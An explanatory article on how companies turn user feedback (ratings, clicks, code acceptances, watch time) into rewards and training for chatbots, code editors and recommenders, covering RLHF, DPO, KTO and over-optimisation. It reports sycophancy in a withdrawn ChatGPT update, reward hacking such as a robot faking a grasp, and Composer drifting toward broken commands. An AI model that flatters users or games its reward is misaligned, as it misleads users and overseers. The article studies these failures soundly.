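# Human feedback and interaction signals as training data for deployed AI models

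## How a user's action becomes a change in a model

Companies that run AI products, such as chatbots, code editors, search engines and video feeds, record what people do with the output and train later versions of the model on some of those records. A feedback signal is any recorded action that a company treats as evidence of how good an output was. Supporters of the practice claim that it makes the product better for the people who use it, and that a company with more users therefore gains a lasting lead over its rivals. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) combines the two claims into a loop in which better answers attract users and more users leave more data to learn from.

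Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the user did not mean as a judgement, such as a click, a skip, a copied answer or a follow-up message. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guide for product designers, makes the same distinction and adds that some actions are both. A public "like" is partly a message to other people, so it does not reliably show what the user wants to see next.

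### Weights, prompts and training steps

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The product uses these probabilities to assemble an answer. The numbers inside the formula are called weights, and Meta's Llama 3 70B has about seventy billion of them. The input text, called the prompt, contains the user's message, the earlier conversation and any instructions the company adds. Researchers call a model a policy when they view it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. In a code editor, the situation is the open file and the cursor position.

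In each training step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out which way to change each weight to improve the results by some numerical standard, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. One step makes almost no visible difference, so training repeats the process many times. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70B chatbot partly on users' heart emojis. The training took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each and ran for one to two days on 256 high-end processors.

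A prompt guides a model's output without changing its weights, while training changes the weights and therefore later outputs, often for everyone. If a user tells a chatbot to keep its answers short, the instruction lasts only for that conversation. Training on many such requests would also shorten answers for people who never asked for that. A company can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation, but they work only while the text is there. In April 2025, OpenAI changed both the system prompt and the model to undo an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem quickly, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy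 in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that one default could not suit all of them.

### From a keystroke to a new version

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs the loop unusually fast. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

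When a programmer ignores a suggestion, the editor has to log a response even though there is no keystroke to record. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a similar system, which records a rejection if the user makes some other edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. The system therefore also records a rejection when the user has simply stepped away from the computer.

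Next, the company decides which records to keep. This choice can change what the model learns, even when it looks like routine cleanup. Cursor's engineers at first discarded records in which Composer, its coding agent, had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that training then favoured broken commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because a discarded record could never carry a penalty. The engineers put those records back in as failures.

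The remaining records need a number. A reward is the number that a company assigns to each action of the policy, and training tries to raise its average. Cursor's simplified example for Tab gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which comes to p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance gains 0.15 and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the best policy shows a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. How much interruption a programmer should put up with is a product decision, and here it sits inside the reward. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size.)

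*TRACE* (2026), a system for finding dissatisfied users of AI agents, gives explicit signals a weight of 1.0 and implicit ones 0.8 or 0.5. It multiplies each weight by the detector's confidence and takes the highest product as the session's score. A session goes on to diagnosis if it has an explicit signal or scores at least 0.7. Because the products aren't added up, a session whose only signals have weight 0.5 can't qualify, however many it has.

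Then training adjusts the weights. Cursor uses a policy gradient method for Tab, which estimates how the average reward J would respond to a change in the weights θ:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the situation, a is the suggestion, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that suggestion, and R is the reward. Each update makes rewarded suggestions a little more likely and penalised ones a little less likely, in proportion to the reward. The average E is over suggestions drawn from the current policy, but each update changes the policy, so the suggestions already logged come from an earlier version. To get more on-policy data, which is data produced by the version now in training, Cursor has to deploy the new version to users. The full cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab and about five hours for Composer.

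The company tests each new version before release and rejects many of them. In November 2025 GitHub reported that it had tried nearly thirty models for its Copilot edit suggestions over the summer, and that none was good enough to replace the one in use. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT. Its review process combined automated tests, trials by experienced staff, safety checks and a small experiment on users.

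Once the new version is released, users' responses to it become the next batch of records. Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. This suggests that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and benefited mostly from seeing fewer bad ones.

### What an A/B test can show

The experiment on users is usually an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one and compares how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the version they used.

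Meta tested versions of its chatbot trained on users' heart reactions against the old version, with about a million prompts for each. The old version received hearts on 0.1% of prompts, roughly 1,000, and the most strongly trained one on 0.128%, roughly 1,280. Chance typically moves such a difference by about 48 hearts, so a gap of 280 is well outside it. A more mildly trained version gained only 97 hearts, about twice what chance typically produces. Even that may overstate the evidence, because Han and colleagues randomised users but calculated as though every prompt were independent, and one enthusiastic user can send many prompts. After a correction for this, the larger gain would probably still be distinguishable from chance, but the smaller one might not be.

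An A/B test compares whole versions of a model, which differ in more than one way. In Cursor's test of Composer, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, but the new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users by itself. A/B tests also cover only the behaviour the company chose to measure, and only while the test runs. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew had looked good in its A/B test because the users who tried it liked it.

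### Annotators and users

Companies paid people to judge model outputs before they had many users to learn from, and they still do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI screened them with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, contractors also got a video and a paid trial period. In both projects, two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance on a two-way choice. Annotators therefore still disagree a good deal even with guidelines, and the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that the resulting score also reflects the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the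 interface.

Users give feedback by their own standards and for their own reasons, with no guidelines and nobody checking their work. Han and colleagues consider the lack of guidelines an advantage, since written guidelines record what researchers think users want. A user also knows things that an annotator can't, such as whether the advice fitted the situation. But guidelines exist partly to stop annotators from rewarding the wrong thing. Meta's users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a valid one, so the reward model (a second model that predicts people's reactions) sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found people in public chat logs praising a model to encourage it to carry out harmful requests.

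### The main signals

Explicit ratings come from a small and unrepresentative group of users. According to Microsoft's design guidelines, people with moderate views tend not to rate at all. The balance of positive and negative feedback also depends on how users give it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tabulates two months of ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, about three quarters of which were thumbs-up. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the tone of Google programmers' follow-up messages to a coding assistant and found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. Although the products and users differ, the most likely reason for the gap is that users have to write again after a bad answer but not after a good one.

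How often follow-up messages contain feedback depends on the definition. Nam and colleagues looked for sentiment. Liu and colleagues also counted rewording a request or asking for more detail as negative feedback, and by that definition more than half of the messages late in a conversation contain some. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 454 and 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in two public collections.

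Accepted code suggestions are plentiful by comparison. Google's engineers accept 38% of completions, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), and *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a rate of about a third at the company ZoomInfo. Yet acceptance varies a lot with the programmer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and could predict the programmer's decision before the suggestion appeared, with 92% accuracy on a balanced sample. Two of the strongest predictors were the programmer's past acceptance rate and the version of the editor. Acceptance was associated with older versions, although the company said that newer editors tended to carry newer models.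 According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, aiming for a high acceptance rate can also favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so GitHub now also counts the characters that stay in the code.

| Signal | How common | Time to arrive | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator's comparison | As many as the company pays for | About 10 minutes of work each for *WebGPT*, after recruitment and training | The annotator's reading of the guidelines; the layout of the task |
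| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns in Google's coding chat (Nam and colleagues); 1–3% of users in a figure cited by Chang and colleagues | Usually moments after reading | Strong feelings; pleasure at being agreed with |
| Emoji reaction | Hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages (Han and colleagues) | Usually moments after reading | A cheerful tone; a friendly way to say goodbye |
| Click | Routine in search results and feeds; infrequent on links in chatbot answers (Chang and colleagues) | Seconds | Curiosity; a prominent position on the screen |
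| Swipe or skip | Possible on every item in a feed | Seconds | Hurry; having seen the item before |
| Watch time | Available for every video played | As long as the viewing lasts | The video's length; a screen left running |
| Accepted code suggestion | About 30–38% of suggestions shown | Seconds | Habit; a short, safe suggestion; a plan to rewrite it |
| Regenerated answer | Only when a user asks for another version | As soon as the user has read enough | A vague request; curiosity about an alternative |
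| Follow-up message | From 8% of turns to over half of late messages, depending on the definition | Seconds to hours; within an hour for most Composer edits | An unclear first request; the next stage of the task |
| Return the next day | One yes or no per user, for all of the day's outputs together | A day | Work schedule; habit; lack of an alternative |

For most implicit signals, a missing action is harder to interpret than an action. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models copying as Y = Y* × T, where Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act on that judgement. A copy therefore means that both Y* and T were 1. If the user didn't copy the answer, it may have been bad, or it may have been good and the user simply read it, as people usually do in casual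 conversation. Silence at the end of a chat is ambiguous in the same way. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tried treating a user's departure as a sign that the last message was poor, but acknowledges that a user may stay to complain.

Slow signals come closer to what a company ultimately cares about, but they are harder to trace to any one answer. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the tone of a programmer's messages over four weeks and whether that programmer used the assistant in the next four. At Meta, a ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. Neither figure separates the effect of good answers from that of cheerful or committed users. Cursor expects its feedback to become slower as Composer takes on longer jobs and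 users check in only every few hours. However, users would then be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

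## How comparisons and ratings are turned into rewards

Cursor could write the reward for Tab by hand because accepting a suggestion is a clear event. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to judge samples of the model's output, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the policy to score well on the reward model.

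In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train reward models for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

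In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used about 65,000 comparisons to train models that summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*). Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3B-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Differences in summary length explained part of this gap, and about a third of the gap between feedback-trained and imitation-only models at 6.7B. In 2022 OpenAI extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3.

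### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns choices into scores. It gives every answer to a prompt a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that raters will choose A with probability σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69.

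The reward model has to estimate these scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a loss, which is a quantity for training to minimise:

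loss = −average of log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the rater chose A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B.

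Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the example answers written by its contractors averaged zero. The gap between two scores reflects how often raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If 95% of raters pick the version without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. If only 60% pick the answer without a dangerous dose of a medicine, because the rest miss the error, the gap is 0.4.

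InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which was quicker than judging pairs separately. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, but each answer appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted to those answers and predicted new choices less well. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step solved the problem. The choice of answers also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the data may teach format and crude refusals but little about subtle truthfulness.

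### The training objective

The policy then trains to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's answer to it, and π_ref is the starting model, which has normally already learned from examples of good answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the log ratio is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 points of reward.

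The reward term keeps the policy from merely imitating its examples, including the poor ones. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring phrasings and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a third term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text accurately, because RLHF had lowered its results on some public language tests.

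This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives them equal chances. With β = 1, the best policy gives A 69% of the time, which matches the split among raters. With β = 0.1, the penalty is weaker and the best policy gives A 99.97% of the time, so practically everyone gets the answer that about seven in ten raters prefer.

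### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF in this form is expensive, because the developer has to run several models and generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

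Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

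Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer (y_w) more likely and the rejected one (y_l) less likely, relative to the starting model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. The full method did at least as well as the usual form of RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

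DPO learns only from pairs that somebody has already judged. A separate reward model can score new answers to prompts that have no human labels, and OpenAI used about 31,000 such prompts in the last stage of training InstructGPT.

### Ratings of single answers

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and the user has usually seen no other answer to the same prompt. Pairing a liked answer to one prompt with a disliked answer to another doesn't solve this, because the second prompt may have been an awkward tax question that would have drawn a thumbs-down whatever the answer. The two Z terms also no longer cancel, since Z depends on the prompt. Another problem is that some people give a thumbs-up more readily than others. This hardly matters in a comparison, where the same person judges both answers.

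One solution is to train the reward model as a classifier that predicts the rating. The model gives each answer a score s, and the predicted probability of a thumbs-up is p = σ(s). The loss is −log p after a thumbs-up and −log(1 − p) after a thumbs-down. The company then uses s or p as the reward. Meta's model of heart reactions is similar.

The classifier's score will partly reflect how easy the prompt was. In principle this is harmless, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In practice, though, a classifier can predict ratings well without learning much about answers. Some of the strongest predictors in Jiang and colleagues' study, such as the editor version, had nothing to do with the suggested code. A developer should therefore test whether the classifier can rank different answers to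 the same prompt, rather than rely on its overall accuracy.

The other common solution trains the policy directly on answers with a label of good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named their method Kahneman-Tversky optimisation after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people experience outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each answer, let r be log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and let the reference point z₀ be the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The value of the answer is

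v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is good
v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is bad

and training maximises the average value. The reference point takes the place of the missing second answer. Crudely pushing up the probability of good answers makes the whole policy drift, so z₀ rises along with r and nothing is gained. To make progress, training has to pick out what distinguishes the good answers. (Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by matching prompts with the answers to other prompts in the same batch.)

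The constants λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. The Claude ratings mentioned earlier have about three thumbs-up for each thumbs-down, so each bad example would need two to three times the weight of a good one. The logistic curve also flattens at both ends, so an answer has little influence if the policy ranks it very differently from its label. This helps when the label is a mistake, but it also means KTO can fail to learn from hard examples whose labels are correct.

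In experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1B to 30B parameters. The test most similar to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data trained KTO on only one answer per prompt. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, which was trained on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it outperforms DPO. Every answer in that dataset had a label, but most users never rate anything, and KTO does not correct for which users choose to.

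KTO and the classifier above are related. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies KTO's loss to a model that answers only yes or no and obtains a variant of logistic regression, the standard way to fit such a classifier.

### Three assumptions about raters

All these methods assume that raters share one scale. Suppose three people rank three answers, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best fit scores all three answers equally, which predicts an even split on every pair. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, connects the problem to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one and still meet a few basic conditions of fairness.

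Differences between groups of contractors only modestly reduced the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models. OpenAI divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy. But OpenAI had screened and instructed all of the contractors. Chatbot users have much less in common, so the drop in accuracy is probably larger for them.

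The methods also treat raters' mistakes as random. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two answers widens. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Random mistakes do limited harm because they average out over many comparisons, but systematic mistakes remain. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time because it was biased towards length. Collecting more comparisons from raters who share a bias would only make a reward model reproduce that bias more closely.

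Finally, the methods assume that what people prefer is good for them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Similarly, a language model can learn to give confident answers that the rater can't check. Even careful raters apply whichever standard they are given. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Another danger is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) raises the question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers at all. A company can have different annotators write prompts and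 judge answers, but in a deployed product the user does both, as happened with the flattering ChatGPT update.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor target for training. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but more made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to represent.

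Measuring the effect precisely takes more human labels than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from these labels, and the policies trained against the smaller models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
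R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. In the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data.

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing answers with high scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so true quality still rises, on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model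 may score length itself, and training then lengthens answers well past the point where extra length helps.

The KL penalty limits this damage but doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. DPO can cause the same damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and finds that correcting for length doesn't remove the decline in quality.

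Fresh feedback should help more. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final score rises by b·d·log k, provided that a and b stay constant. Christiano and colleagues had already found that collecting judgements during training stopped the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. This is a good theoretical argument for learning from a live product, where users keep reacting to the latest version, but it applies only to errors that users' reactions would correct. Real users can reward flattery in every round, whereas the gold model in these experiments is right by definition.

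More feedback also helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified setting where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, s is the standard deviation of answer quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with more draws. If K is large and p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4. A firm with 100,000 comparisons would have a maximum gain only about 8% below that of a rival with a million.

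The formula also gives a rule for setting the penalty. K should grow roughly with the logarithm of M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70B reward model instead of people. For their smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line explained 57%. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment supports diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The experiment also kept the judge and the kind of task fixed. A company whose users bring new kinds of task, or change their minds about what they want, might gain more from extra data than these results suggest.

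### Preference data in 2026

Companies still buy much of their preference data. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer often discards much of the early data while the two sides are still refining the instructions. Annotators commonly rate how strongly they prefer one answer over another on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which answer was preferred before training the reward model. Developers also want the data to be on-policy or close to it, so a batch tends to become less useful if they can't use it promptly.

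AI feedback is the main substitute for human feedback. Another model compares the answers, sometimes using written criteria, and many new teams use this method to avoid collecting human data. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models isn't publicly known. Some tasks need no judge because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, code passes its tests, or every sentence in a poem begins with the letter g. Developers can use the result of the check directly as a reward, or pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and train on the comparison. Preferences remain most useful where no right answer exists, as with tone or the clarity of an explanation. Much of the paid human work has moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do.

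Products collect comparisons too. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they prefer, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per request and trains on the user's selection. Other companies use such choices only to decide which model to release. Arena sells this kind of testing to companies. Visitors to its public site choose between two models' answers, and its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling evaluations.

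## How clicks, swipes and watch time are turned into training data

Recommenders choose which videos, posts or adverts each person sees, and they learned from implicit feedback long before chatbots did. Like a chatbot, a recommender is a policy, but it picks from existing items instead of writing an answer. Recommenders rarely lack interaction data, and the harder task is interpreting it. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users, records about 50 billion interactions a day.

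### From millions of items to a ranked feed

Running a large model on every item for every request would be too slow, so most recommenders work in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system that used one model to pick a few hundred candidates from millions of videos and another to rank them.

X, formerly Twitter, narrows down the posts it might show a user by comparing lists of numbers. In the ranking code that X (2026) released in May, one network turns the user's history into a list and another turns each post into one. The code then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to measure how well they match. Real lists are far longer, but if a user's list were (0.9, 0.2), a cooking post with (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.74 and a football post with (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.27, so the cooking post would be more likely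 to be kept.

Another model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, pausing on it or blocking its author. To train a model like this, a company stores a row for every item it showed, with a 1 for each action the user took and a 0 for each action the user didn't take. Each prediction then works like the thumbs-up classifier in the previous section. The final score is a weighted sum:

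score = Σ weight × P(action)

Suppose a video app gives a click a weight of 1, a like a weight of 5 and a skip a weight of −0.1. It is choosing between a prank video that many people open but few finish and a bicycle repair video that fewer people open but most viewers finish.

| Video | Click | Finish | Like | Skip | Score if finishing has weight 1 | Score if finishing has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
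| Prank | 30% | 6% | 1% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Bicycle repair | 12% | 9% | 3% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The prank ranks higher with the first set of weights and the repair video with the second, although the predictions are identical. More data can make the predictions more accurate, but it can't determine how much a finished video should count.

In Twitter's 2023 system, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster then responded to it, according to figures cited in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter kept these weights outside its code because it changed them often. In the code that X released in September 2025, all 30 weights default to zero and the real values are missing, so outsiders can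 see which actions X predicts but not how much weight each one gets. The 15 predicted actions now include pausing on a post, which Twitter's earlier formula didn't seem to count. Narayanan had welcomed that omission because people pause on things they would never choose to share.

Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals, and its engineers found fixed weights hard to tune. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a replacement called P-Score. A network learns to predict each action separately, then passes what it has learned about the user and the video to a final layer that outputs a single score. This lets the score combine the actions differently for different users, though the engineers still decide how much each action counts when they train the final layer.

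*Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates videos for users and uses clicks, likes and purchases as the main reward. A video loses points only if its quality or its match with the user's interests falls below a threshold. For example, with a quality threshold of 0.7 and a penalty strength of 2, a video with quality 0.6 loses 0.2 points, while one with quality 0.9 gets no bonus.

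### From clicks to watch time

Ranking by clicks favours misleading titles and thumbnails, so YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time per showing, as *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains. Its engineers adapted an ordinary click classifier by weighting each click in training in proportion to the time the user then spent watching, and giving each showing without a click a weight of one.

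Suppose 1,000 showings of a video produce 20 clicks, with an average watch time of 300 seconds. Each click is weighted by its watch time, for a total of 6,000, and each of the other 980 showings has a weight of 1. The classifier therefore learns odds of 6,000/980, or 6.1, close to the true average of 6.0 seconds per showing. A second video with a misleading thumbnail gets 50 clicks, but people leave after 60 seconds on average. Its odds are 3,000/950, or 3.2, so it ranks lower despite getting more clicks. The blog post *Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020) derives in general terms why the odds approximate watch time per showing. The approximation depends on clicks being rare. If half of all showings led to a click, the odds would be twice the true average.

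Watch time is biased toward long videos, which can collect more of it than short ones. To correct for this, the second version of Kuaishou's system groups the videos in a user's history by length and ranks each new viewing time within its group, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and that is longer than they watched 90% of videos of similar length, the score is about 0.9.

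A good measure of viewing can still be a poor target when used alone. In one live test, Kuaishou trained OneRec only to raise a predicted viewing rate. When the model generated 32 candidates per request, this training increased its watch-time gain over the existing recommender from 1.62% to 3.17%. But it also widened the drop in the number of videos people viewed, from 4.18% to 9.87% below the existing recommender's. The OneRec team did not take the extra watch time as proof of better recommendations, though people may have been happy to watch fewer videos for longer. Training on P-Score instead raised watch time in the main app by 0.21% and the number of videos viewed by 0.17%.

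P-Score also missed some problems. OneRec began to show more clips from viral content farms, which mostly repackage other people's videos, unless engineers filtered them out. The team reduced the reward for these clips whenever their share rose above a target. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time stayed about the same. The reward therefore combined users' behaviour with Kuaishou's own judgement of what was good for the platform.

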